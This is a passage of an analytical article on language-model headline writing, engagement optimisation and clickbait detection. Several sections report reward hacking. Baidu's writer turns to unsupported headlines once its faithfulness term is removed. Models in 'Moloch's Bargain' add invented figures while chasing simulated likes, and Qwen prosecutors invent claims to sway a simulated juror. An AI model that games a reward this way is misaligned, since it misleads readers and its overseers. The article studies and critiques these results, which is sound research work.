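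Training on the combined reward added another 0.91 points, and the ranker added 0.29. Personal data therefore contributed at most about a ninth of the final gain, and without error bars even that might be chance. Most of the benefit came from writing several headlines and testing them, although the paper presents the system as a way to personalise headlines. The two middle versions used upper confidence bound, the rule behind LOLA, so the results don't isolate the effect of Thompson sampling.

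Similar systems on other Chinese platforms have produced gains of similar size. On the social platform Xiaohongshu, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quality*, generated 30 headlines for each advertisement and showed each user the one closest in meaning to their profile. Click-through rates rose by 1.4%. For search advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, *HLLM-Creator* (2025) divided users into 256 groups and wrote titles for them. The click rate rose by 1.8% on advertisements where a personalised title was selected.

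Alibaba's shopping platform had an early failure similar to Baidu's. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO on 50,000 pairs of product titles, but its titles beat the human-written ones only 42.1% of the time. They traced this to pairs with too few views to show which title was better. After they gave more weight to large differences that also appeared in a duplicate test, the new titles drew 1.11% more clicks than the human-written ones.

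A much larger figure comes from the short-video app Kuaishou. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a click-trained scorer to choose among notifications written by a language model. Clicks rose by 14.08% where the new text replaced older machine-written notifications, and by 4.03% across a pool that also included human-written ones. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists reported gains of 1% to 14.5% across several industries, with the caveat that companies often changed other parts of their systems at the same time.

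### Training without the faithfulness term

Baidu's researchers also trained versions of the writer with parts of the reward removed, and compared the resulting headlines offline on 50,000 items. The click score in the table below comes from the reward model. A second model estimated how well the item's content supports each headline, and the last column measures how much the headline's wording overlaps with the editor's.

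| Training | Predicted click score | Support by the article | Overlap with editor's headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.16 | 75.66 | 44.09 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 | 30.92 |
| No variety bonus | 11.29 | 79.32 | 31.06 |
| No faithfulness term | 12.79 | 47.32 | 11.65 |
| Neither | 12.86 | 44.32 | 10.86 |

Removing the faithfulness term from training raised the predicted click score from 11.38 to 12.79 but lowered support by the article from 80.17 to 47.32. The reward model gave its highest scores to headlines that the articles often didn't support. Compared with imitation, training raised the click score by 3.63 without the faithfulness term and by 2.22 with it, so including the term reduced the gain by about two-fifths.

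No reader saw the unconstrained headlines, so the experiment shows only which headlines the scorer rates highly. The 12% rise in score doesn't mean 12% more clicks. If the published score is the reward model's raw output, a gap of 1.41 means the model predicts an 80% chance that the higher-scoring headline has the higher click rate.

Chen and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking that produces "clickbait" or invented claims. Readers might actually click those headlines more, or the headlines might be so unlike anything in the logs that the scorer rates them inaccurately. Only a live test could distinguish these explanations, and it would mean deliberately showing misleading headlines to the public.

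The click score may not be the only cause of the fall in support. Every version kept the reward for differing from the original headline, and without a faithfulness check, inventing something is an easy way to differ. A version with neither term would have made the experiment cleaner.

Xiaohongshu's results suggest that the details of the system matter. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed their own quality reward, which was based on human labels, support for the headlines fell only from 76.72 to 75.09, although their overlap with the reference headlines fell by more. Their system also rewarded predicted clicks and variety, but not departures from the original. The two companies' systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

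At Kuaishou, Bie and colleagues tried training their notification-writing model on the click score with DPO and two reinforcement learning methods. Celebrities' names and specific numbers often raise clicks sharply, and the researchers found that training could amplify the preference for them until the model put invented details into notifications. The same kind of amplification made "shocking" common in the Yale model's headlines, but a false name or number is worse than an overused adjective. Kuaishou therefore kept the scorer for choosing among finished notifications and trained the writing model on examples instead.

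Choosing among finished texts is safer only if the texts are faithful. Baidu's support score of 80.17 is an average for the headlines its writer generates, not for those the bandit and ranker then show. If unsupported headlines attract more clicks, the headlines readers see will be less faithful than that average.

A support score also can't detect what a headline leaves out. "Switzerland has one request for its voters" would pass, because the article does contain a request. *RedOne 2.0* (2025) gives a real example from a model that rewrites titles on a social platform. The original title warned people not to buy the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto. The rewrite advised them to "Avoid these pitfalls for your Kansai trip" and didn't mention the card, which was the useful part. Such omissions weren't typical, since human reviewers found 11.9% fewer vague titles overall. Still, a faithfulness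 term mainly guards against headlines that deceive, which is what Ben Smith means by clickbait, and does little about headlines that withhold information.

### Does longer dwell time rule out clickbait?

Chen and colleagues argue that the headlines are faithful to their content and not mere clickbait, because dwell time rose by 0.87% along with clicks. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since people who feel tricked often leave quickly, and a large fall in dwell time would have been a warning sign.

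But the paper doesn't define dwell time. If it means the average time per click, readers stayed slightly longer after each click. If it means the total time each user spent on items in the feed, readers spent about 2.4% less time per click, because total time rose by 0.87% while clicks rose by about 3.4%. The rise in clicks combines 0.79% more impressions with a 2.57% higher click rate (1.0079 × 1.0257 ≈ 1.034). Under the second definition, time per click also fell in the other versions, by 1.2% in the one with the smallest gain in clicks and by 2.2% in the next.

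Even a genuine rise in the average time per click could hide many disappointed readers. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 60 seconds on an item. Under a new headline, 100 of them leave after two seconds and the other 900 stay for 67. The average still rises by 0.8%, to 60.5 seconds. *Time Matters* (2024) found that reading times in a day of clicks on Microsoft's MSN News had a long-tailed distribution, in which a small number of very long visits can pull up the average.

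Average dwell time can also change because people click on different things. Baidu's feed mixes articles with videos, and if the new headlines drew more clicks to longer items, dwell time would rise without anyone being more satisfied. *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) found that the link between an article's length and its reading time was strongest for political news and weakest for technology. It also found that people who left quickly had often learned enough from the title, so an unusually informative headline can lead to a short visit.

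Withholding information from a headline has the opposite effect. A reader who clicks on "Switzerland has one request for its voters" has to find the request, and an article that saves it for the last paragraph will keep that reader longer than one that gives it immediately. Longer dwell time can therefore reflect searching rather than interest. Baidu also didn't measure dwell time for headlines written without the faithfulness term, which would have been the most relevant comparison, so it is unknown whether dwell time would have fallen without that term.

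Companies can check better by counting the people who leave early, which reveals the disappointed tenth that an average hides. Kuaishou trained its notification-writing model only on notifications for which fewer than 40% of views were short, more than half were long and under 1% brought an explicit negative reaction. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) takes a similar approach, arguing that very short visits give readers little or nothing and that extra time matters less once a visit is already long.

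Another option is to measure whether people finish the article. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes research on Japan's most popular news app, where low-quality articles often had high click rates but readers were less likely to reach the end. When the app restricted its personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, click rates and sales rose in a very large live test. Advertisers can also check whether people buy, which is a clearer sign that a click was worthwhile than any available for news. In *RELATE* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues, another Baidu team, trained an ad-writing model on predicted purchases and other conversions, with penalties for factual errors and misleading claims.

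### Different headlines for the same story

When a feed shows everyone the same headline, people who never open the article at least all learn the same thing from it. Under Baidu's system, some users would read that Switzerland wants voters to keep a fee, while others would read only that the country has a request.

The difference could depend on social group. Chen and colleagues say that features such as education help the ranker find groups that prefer "curiosity-driven titles over informative ones". If less educated readers clicked more on teasers, the system would show them more teasers, and those who didn't click would learn less from the feed than better-educated readers. The paper doesn't report which groups got which headlines, so it doesn't show whether this happened. The ranker could also give informative headlines to readers who prefer them, which wouldn't be possible if everyone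 got the same curiosity-driven headline.

Faithfulness checks wouldn't reveal such a split because they examine one headline at a time. For an article about a factory closing, "Factory closes after years of losses" and "Factory closure costs 400 jobs" could both be accurate, but readers who saw only one would have a different idea of the story from readers who saw only the other. Editors and outside critics would struggle to notice this unless the platform recorded every version and who saw it.

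Xiaohongshu's advertisements show how large the changes can be. For an advertisement about anti-ageing injections, the system generated one headline advising "women of suitable age" not to neglect the area around the mouth, and another advising young people to start early to prevent sagging cheeks. The young readers may not have been worried about this before. Advertisers on Xiaohongshu must approve generated headlines before they run, and at Meta, Jiang and colleagues let advertisers choose which versions to use. Baidu's paper describes no such approval by the people who made the articles and videos.

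Media executives interviewed for NewscastStudio's *Dak's Take* (2025) expect the practice to spread, with the same news item appearing with different headlines, footage or framing for each viewer. Audiences may be less keen. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, close to half of respondents were comfortable with automated personalisation of news, fewer than for weather, music or television. The survey covered how stories are selected for people, not how headlines are rewritten for them.

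## Language models competing for a simulated audience

Baidu didn't show readers the headlines its writer produced without a faithfulness term. Simulating the readers lets researchers study such a writer without misleading anyone. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over an audience played by another language model, in experiments on sales, elections and social media. The social media experiment is the closest to headline writing, because the models wrote short posts about real news articles. The paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is best known for its claim that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

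Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who borrowed the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In the essay, Moloch stands for competition that drives everyone to behave in ways nobody wants.

### How the contest worked

El and Zou used two open models with eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model 1,024 training articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and told it to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, who each compared two posts about the same article and picked the one they would like, and the post chosen by the majority won.

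The readers were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini played people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they couldn't check either post against it.

The researchers trained the models in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate the winning posts and discards the losing ones. *Text feedback* does the same but also teaches the model to predict what each reader thought of the two posts. For example, if Dorothy found a post about a house fire cold, the model would learn to produce that comment. The researchers hoped that learning readers' reasons would help the model write.

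After training, El and Zou asked the simulated readers to choose between posts from the trained and untrained versions of each model. The *excess win rate* is the share of these contests that the trained version won, minus 50%. A score of +7.5 points means that the trained version won 57.5% of the time.

The abstract calls this a "7.5% engagement boost", but that doesn't mean a post would get 7.5% more likes on a real feed. The simulated readers had to like one of the two posts, while real users can ignore both, so a post could win most of its comparisons and still get hardly any extra likes.

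### The social media results

GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The table gives the share of posts it flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Simulated readers | Model | Training | Excess win rate (points) | Disinformation | Unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film characters | Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Film characters | Qwen | Winning posts | +5.44 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
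| Film characters | Qwen | Posts and comments | +7.51 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Film characters | Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Film characters | Llama | Winning posts | +2.82 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Film characters | Llama | Posts and comments | +2.43 | 5.53% | 1.37% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | None | – | 2.70% | 1.73% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Winning posts | +2.37 | 2.38% | 1.50% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Posts and comments | +5.70 | 4.79% | 1.66% |
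| Demographic profiles | Llama | None | – | 5.86% | 1.30% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Winning posts | +5.10 | 4.39% | 1.20% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Posts and comments | +5.83 | 5.66% | 1.33% |

The 188.6% figure is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in the third row. The percentages match whole numbers of posts out of about 1,024, so GPT-4o flagged roughly 17 posts before training and 49 after.

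An editor commenting on Language Log mocked the figure's "spurious precision", and the second version of the experiment shows the complaint is fair. Qwen again ended at 4.79% after training on posts and comments, but the rise was only 77% this time because the untrained model started at 2.70%. The untrained model had no contact with either audience, so the two starting rates should have been about the same. The gap between them is much larger than the variation between the three runs, so that variation understates the uncertainty.

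Llama produced less disinformation after training with either method, even though its posts won more contests. All eight trained models in the table beat their untrained versions, but only three, all versions of Qwen, produced more disinformation. Untrained Llama had a higher rate of disinformation than any of those three, so choosing Llama over Qwen would have added more disinformation than training Qwen did.

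El and Zou average the four percentage changes for the film-character audience and report a 71% rise in disinformation. This gives the most weight to Qwen, whose rate could triple because it started so low. Averaging the rates themselves gives 4.72% before training and 5.23% after, a rise of 11%.

The changes in unsafe encouragement are too small to support strong conclusions. With film characters as the simulated readers, all four trained models had higher rates than before training, but Llama's largest increase, from 0.98% to 1.37%, is about four more posts per thousand. With demographic profiles as the readers, three of the four rates fell.

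El and Zou acknowledge that the results for disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on the audience, and the paper's most quoted number comes from one of its least consistent results. Populist language in the election task and misrepresented products in the sales task rose more consistently, so the general argument doesn't depend only on the social media results.

### What counted as disinformation

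GPT-4o checked whether each post introduced any "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that weren't in the prompt, which included the article. Any such claim would count as disinformation, even a correct figure that the model writing the post had learned in training. A post with an invented quotation, or one that blamed the wrong person, could still pass.

The paper's example is an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. Untrained Qwen gave no casualty figures. After training on winning posts, it correctly wrote that at least 78 people had died and 180 were injured. After training on posts and comments, it wrote that the bomb had killed 80, an error that may be rounding rather than exaggeration.

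The test counts posts with an unsupported figure, so a higher count could mean that a model has become less accurate or only that it uses more numbers and has more chances to get one wrong. Numerals attracted clicks at Upworthy, and the simulated readers may have favored them too. If so, training could have made Qwen's posts more informative as well as more often wrong.

People checked GPT-4o's judgements on 20 of the social media posts, ten with an unsupported figure and ten without. It was right about nine in each group. Ten clean posts are too few to estimate its rate of false alarms accurately, which matters because nearly all the posts are clean. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean posts, about 15 of the 17 posts it flagged from untrained Qwen would be false alarms. For unsafe encouragement, it missed four of the ten posts that people considered harmful.

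Unsupported figures also can't explain most of Qwen's success. Even if all the flagged posts, 4.79% of the total, had won their contests, they would have added only 2.4 points to the win rate compared with an even split. At least five of the 7.5 points Qwen gained therefore came from posts that GPT-4o didn't flag. Disinformation in this experiment was mostly a by-product of training, and a publisher could discard all the flagged posts and keep most of the gain.

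The readers' choices may not have caused all of the rise, either. If 1.66% of posts contain an unsupported figure, at most about 3.3% of pairs contain one, so such posts can make up no more than that share of the winners. But Qwen, which was trained to imitate the winners, reached 3.97%. The starting rate is uncertain, so this is weak evidence, but fine-tuning itself may have made the model more likely to include unsupported figures.

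*The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives some support to that explanation. Models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, and so did models fine-tuned on the same amount of Reddit text. Nobody had trained them to win an audience's approval. Qwen learned from its own posts rather than other people's, so the comparison isn't exact. El and Zou could have measured this effect by training another copy of each model on randomly chosen posts.

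Baidu's writer lost its faithfulness when the researchers removed the term that rewarded it. Qwen was explicitly instructed throughout to stay faithful to the facts, but three of its four trained versions still added unsupported figures more often. An instruction in the prompt is therefore a weak substitute for checking the output.

### Whether the simulated readers resemble real ones

El and Zou tested only their sales task on people. They showed participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from its untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9 points in the simulation.

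This is good evidence that some of what the model learned also appeals to people. The calculated probability of getting a result this strong by chance is below one in a thousand, but the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, when 38 people made them about the same 49 pairs. Nobody bought anything, so the choices were only stated preferences. The test shows that the trained model was more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people reward deception, because few of the descriptions in the sales task misrepresented the product.

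No comparable test exists for the news posts. Earlier experiments with Upworthy's headlines give reason for caution, because GPT-4o mini greatly underestimated the effect of questions on clicks, and personas made two other models worse at picking winners. Twenty characters played by one model may also respond more like one reader than like twenty different readers. The newsletter article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, which reported only the Qwen results, called the small number of simulated people "a significant limitation".

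*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found signs of a shared taste among language models. In a simulated social network, how much engagement a character's posts received depended more on which model wrote them than on which character the model was playing. All the models responded unusually often to posts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whatever characters they were playing.

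A model trained to write for a simulated audience could just learn the style of the model playing that audience. When El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini to write for film characters that it also played, learning from posts and comments made it lose slightly more often than before. One possible explanation is that Qwen and Llama had gained partly by learning to write like GPT-4o mini, which already wrote that way. This explanation is uncertain, because GPT-4o mini did gain a little with the demographic profiles.

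Simulated readers can also be trained on records of real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese platform. The simulator uses a person's last 150 interactions to predict whether they will like, share, save or dislike the next item. Repeating the news-post experiment with such a simulator would be more informative than adding film characters.

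In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used real votes instead. They trained a reward model on about 360,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as highly as the one it answered, then used it to train six language models. The models generally became less truthful, even when this training used only ordinary chatbot conversations and no Reddit text, but those versions also generally produced less toxic language.

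Scott and Roberts conclude that Reddit's votes themselves conflict with accuracy. The Qwen result fits this conclusion, but Scott and Roberts didn't train any models with an unrelated reward for comparison, so reinforcement learning in general may have caused some of the decline.

### Later experiments on persuasion and competition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites *Moloch's Bargain* as showing that training for an audience's approval increases harmful behaviour, but doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation fell. Like the other 2026 studies discussed here, it doesn't repeat the news-post experiment.

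The closest study is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026). They had Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence to persuade a juror played by a larger Qwen model. The fixed list made invented claims easier to identify than in an open-ended post. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

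When the juror began at 10%, training increased the average rise Qwen3-8B achieved from 37 to 86 percentage points, and its invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The effect was much larger than in the news posts, perhaps because the prosecutor had to change a sceptic's mind, while the posts only had to be slightly more likeable than their rivals.

Wei and colleagues also examined whether made-up claims helped persuade the juror, using 8,800 simulated trials and adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but logical arguments were also associated with it. The reward didn't depend on which tactics the model used, so training could reinforce whichever ones it found first.

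Telling Qwen3-8B which tactics were unacceptable reduced its use of them by 14% before training, but the benefit faded during training. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but also removed much of the gain in persuasiveness. This penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the evidence. The researchers trained only Qwen models as prosecutors, so the experiment can't show why Llama behaved differently.

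These results do not establish the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about, in which one publisher wins readers by exaggerating, its rivals have to do the same, and the exaggeration gets worse each round. In their experiment, each model competed only with itself and its untrained version. The readers also had no memory, so misleading them did not hurt a model's chances the next time.

Penalties can make harmful posts counterproductive. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language models competed for votes in a simulation of Reddit where harmful choices could lead to removals. The three models that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most finished last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. With only ten models, the overall link between making fewer harmful choices and scoring higher could be due to chance,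 and the researchers didn't train the models to win. But a platform that removes harmful posts changes which posts are worth writing. Facebook sought the same effect when it began showing clickbait to fewer people.

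## Detecting clickbait: the Webis corpus and later detectors

A platform that wants to show clickbait to fewer people needs software to recognise it, because a feed has too many headlines for people to check. A *clickbait detector* takes a headline and returns either a yes-or-no label or a score. Facebook built one for its feed, and a headline generator can use one to make its headlines less like clickbait. A detector is usually trained on people's opinions of headlines, which differ from person to person, while a headline scorer is trained on readers' clicks.

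### Labels based on a publisher's reputation

*Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) described an early detector that ran as a browser extension. The extension warned readers about clickbait, let them block headlines they didn't want, and used their choices to block similar ones later. Its reported accuracy was 93% in detecting clickbait and 89% in blocking it.

Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, objected to how Chakraborty's team collected its 15,000 headlines, taking clickbait from sites with a reputation for it and ordinary headlines from respected outlets. Student volunteers who checked the labels agreed closely, but headlines from such different sources are easy to tell apart. A detector trained on them may learn a site's house style instead of what makes a headline clickbait. It would also wrongly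 associate sites like BuzzFeed with clickbait, even though they publish plenty of ordinary headlines.

### How the Webis corpus graded posts

Potthast and colleagues' previous corpus covered a single week, and a detector trained on one week's news can learn that week's topics instead of the style of clickbait. For the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017, they recorded tweets from 27 of the most retweeted English-language news publishers, including The New York Times, Fox News and BuzzFeed, between December 2016 and April 2017. They sampled 38,517 of the roughly 460,000 tweets, taking at most ten a day from each publisher so that the busiest accounts didn't dominate.

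The Webis researchers hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid one cent per tweet. Five people graded each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. In trials, workers had confused gossip with clickbait and overlooked images that gave the answer away, so the final instructions warned about both. Each batch of ten tweets included two with known answers, and the researchers rejected 35.9% of the work.

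The annotators judged how a post came across, because nobody can prove what a journalist intended. Potthast and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses clickbait that works on readers without their noticing.

*Fleiss's kappa* measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P* is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if everyone graded at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 for the four grades and rose to 0.36 when the researchers merged them into "clickbait" and "not clickbait".

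If annotators call a quarter of posts clickbait, two of them would agree on 62.5% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 means they agree on 76%. Careless workers don't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, because the trained experts who labelled the previous corpus had a kappa of only 0.35.

Annotators of the Webis corpus judged 9,276 of the posts, or 24%, to be clickbait by majority vote. BuzzFeed and Breitbart posted significantly more clickbait than the other outlets, while television networks were among those that posted the least. Ben Smith's claim that BuzzFeed didn't do clickbait relied on defining it as deception, but the annotators were judging something broader.

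### Why a score instead of a label

Any post with a link tries to get a click, and people disagree about how much baiting is too much. The researchers therefore asked annotators how heavily each post used clickbait techniques, rather than whether it was clickbait. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) gives an example of a post with little baiting, "Illegal immigrant numbers in US hit lowest level in a decade under Barack Obama". Another post, "Google is the second most powerful brand in the world. See who's first", baits readers more but also informs them.

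Suppose the four grades count as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If five people grade a post "not", "slightly", "slightly", "considerably" and "considerably", its average is 0.40 and the majority label is "not clickbait", by three to two. If one person changes "slightly" to "considerably", the majority label flips, but the average rises only to 0.47. The average therefore shows that the case was close, while the majority label does not.

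Asking for grades also barely reduced agreement among annotators. In a pilot study, an average of 85% of annotators sided with the majority when asked for a yes or no. When they chose from four grades, which the researchers then merged into two, the average was 84%.

### The Clickbait Challenge

The researchers then ran a competition to predict the average grades. They released 19,538 tweets for training and kept 18,979 for testing, and 13 teams submitted working detectors. The main measure was *mean squared error*,

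MSE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *y*ᵢ is the annotators' average for post *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction, and *n* is the number of posts. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. Predicting the overall average for every post gives an error of 0.0735, and five of the 13 teams did worse than that.

Yiwei Zhou's entry won with a mean squared error of 0.033, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half a grade. Zhou's neural network used only the text of the tweet, although the teams also had the linked articles. It was also the fastest entry.

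Potthast and Hagen also scored the entries on yes-or-no labels. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are clickbait, and *recall* is the share of clickbait that the detector flags. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Zhou's detector had a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.68. If 240 of 1,000 posts were clickbait, it would catch 156, miss 84 and wrongly flag about 61 others. Its accuracy of 86% overstates how well it detected clickbait, because most posts weren't clickbait. Another entry flagged almost nothing and caught only 1.2% of the clickbait, but still had an accuracy of 76%.

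### From counting words to reading headlines

The simplest detectors turn a headline into a few measurements. In *Clickbait detection*, Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues (2026) calculate a "baitness" score from punctuation, capital letters, numbers, emotional wording, reading ease and stock phrases. A separate "informativeness" score rises with specific content and falls with vague expressions. "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" scores 0.82 for baitness and 0.18 for informativeness, while "Study Finds 23% Increase in Solar Adoption Across Europe" scores 0.21 and 0.79.

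Such scores are easy to inspect, but they miss most of a headline's meaning. Counting words also loses their order, as does averaging word vectors in Hagar and colleagues' scorer.

Many newer detectors use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a whole text. Others fine-tune a language model such as Google's BERT on labelled headlines.

Detectors can also combine the two approaches. *Click it or Leave it* tested a detector on a pooled collection of English headlines, using OpenAI's embeddings and 15 stylistic measurements, which included superlatives, numerals and the word "you". The F1 was 0.82 with the stylistic measurements alone, 0.86 with the embeddings alone and 0.91 with both, so the simple cues added something that the embeddings hadn't captured.

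Some reported results are higher. In *ClickGuard*, Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) combined BERT with features of this kind and reached accuracies of 92% to 97% on three public datasets. These figures may be optimistic because they come from validation data, which developers often consult while tuning a model.

### Trained detectors and prompted models

In three recent studies, prompted models did worse than the best trained detector.

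| Test headlines | Measure | Best prompted model | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Click it or Leave it*, pooled English | F1 | 0.84 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 717 English | Accuracy | 89.1% (GPT-4o) | 94.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 600 English | Accuracy | 85.8% (GPT-4o) | 87.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 200 English | Accuracy | 65.5% (GPT-4o) | 73.8% |
| Anđelić and colleagues, Croatian | F1 | 0.73 (Mistral 7B) | 0.78 |

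Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine prompting and fine-tuning in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*. They asked GPT-4o to argue for and against each headline, relying on its tendency to support whatever view it is given, and then trained a BERT-based detector on the headline and both arguments. With 16 examples in its prompt, GPT-4o was more accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on all three datasets.

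The prompted models in these studies are also older or smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. Accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the method. Zhang and colleagues' detector was about 21 points less accurate on the hardest dataset than on the easiest, though the hardest had only 800 training headlines.

In *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues had five people label each of 2,907 Croatian headlines, then fine-tuned BERTić, a model pretrained on Croatian and related languages. About 55% of the test headlines were clickbait, so a program that called everything clickbait would have an F1 of 0.71, assuming the scores refer to the clickbait class. Among the prompted models, Mistral's best score was barely above that, and GPT-4.1 never exceeded 0.68. The paper reports that every prompted model beat the simplest baseline,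 which is therefore too generous a comparison. Adding a definition of clickbait and a list of its features to GPT-4.1's English prompt cut its score from 0.60 to 0.30.

### Unfamiliar publishers

Most of these tests split one collection at random, so the training and test headlines come from the same publishers. This can inflate accuracy, just as near-copies of posts inflated Dubach's results on Hacker News. *Click it or Leave it* used a random split of data that included headlines from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and similar sites.

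*A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo* (2023) describes a Romanian collection designed to make the test harder by taking training headlines from three news sites and test headlines from three others. The paper warns that scores are unlikely to reflect real-world performance when a detector was trained on labelled examples from the sites it is tested on.

*Click it or Leave it* provides indirect evidence of the same problem in English. It reports that fine-tuned models had reached F1 scores above 0.95 on standard benchmarks, but a ready-made detector based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored only 0.84 on the pooled headlines. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so moving to new headlines may not explain the whole difference.

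### Teasing isn't the same as misleading

All of these detectors classify headlines mainly by style. Anđelić and colleagues examined the consistent errors of prompted models and found that they closely followed the headlines' wording. The models flagged "Sensation: Niko Kovač new coach of Bayern" and "Iraq: five American soldiers killed in 24 hours" (both translated) as clickbait, though most annotators considered them ordinary news. They missed clickbait headlines that had a serious tone but left out essential context.

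Detecting clickbait style is a different task from judging whether an article supports its headline. Suppose an article reports that a compound in coffee improved the memory of old mice. A style detector would pass the sober headline "Coffee compound improves memory in old age, study finds", but most readers would wrongly assume that the study involved people. The detector would flag "You'll never guess which drink ingredient helped these old mice remember", which is a blatant teaser but makes only accurate claims.

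Aperstein and colleagues accept a question as a headline if it reflects real uncertainty but call it clickbait if it implies something false, and the two can be worded identically. Some teams in the Clickbait Challenge measured how similar posts were to their articles, but this can miss misleading headlines. The sober coffee headline misleads by leaving out the word "mice", yet it is very similar to its article.

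A language model can compare a headline with its article and look for gaps between them. *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs) in Identifying Misleading News Headlines* (2024) gave ChatGPT and Gemini 60 headlines with their articles and asked whether each headline was misleading. People had judged 37 of the headlines misleading, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right 62% of the time.

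Reading the article doesn't remove all disagreement among annotators either. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied headlines and images that mislead by omission. Its annotators sometimes inferred different events from the same headline and picture, so they disagreed about whether the full story contradicted what the two implied.

A detector that has access to the article can also supply what the headline leaves out. *ClickGuard* (2026), a browser extension with the same name as Chawla and colleagues' detector, flags clickbait and summarises the missing information, so readers can satisfy their curiosity without opening the page. This helps when a headline leaves out information, but a misleading headline written in a sober style might never trigger the warning.

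### Whether clickbait gets more clicks

*Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption behind all this work. In the first study, 149 people each saw eight headlines and could press "read more" under any of them. One headline was plain, and each of the others used a typical clickbait device, such as a list, a question or the word "this". The plain headlines got the most clicks, 84, compared with 77 for lists and 59 for questions, and significantly outperformed four of the seven devices. But the headlines were about different stories, so the subject may have mattered more than the style.

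The second study avoided this by giving each of 249 people one of eight headlines for the same article about Iran's nuclear programme. No device made a significant difference. But with about 31 people per headline, the measured gap between two headlines could easily be off by 25 percentage points in either direction. The plain version, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program", was also already interesting.

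These results fit the Upworthy evidence that questions don't help, but they are too imprecise to overturn its finding that vaguer headlines often help. Participants in the first study also knew that no article would follow, so they had little to gain from a teaser.

In the third study, the researchers ran 371 published headlines through four detectors and compared the results with shares, comments and reactions, mostly on Facebook. With three of the detectors, lists and headlines with words like "why" or "this" got more engagement than headlines without clickbait. With the fourth, no clickbait device did. Conclusions about whether clickbait works could therefore depend on the detector used.

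### What disagreement does to estimates

The four detectors had reported accuracies of 90% to 96% on their own test data, but all four gave the same label to only 175 of the 371 headlines (47%). They labeled 139 of these clickbait and 36 not clickbait.

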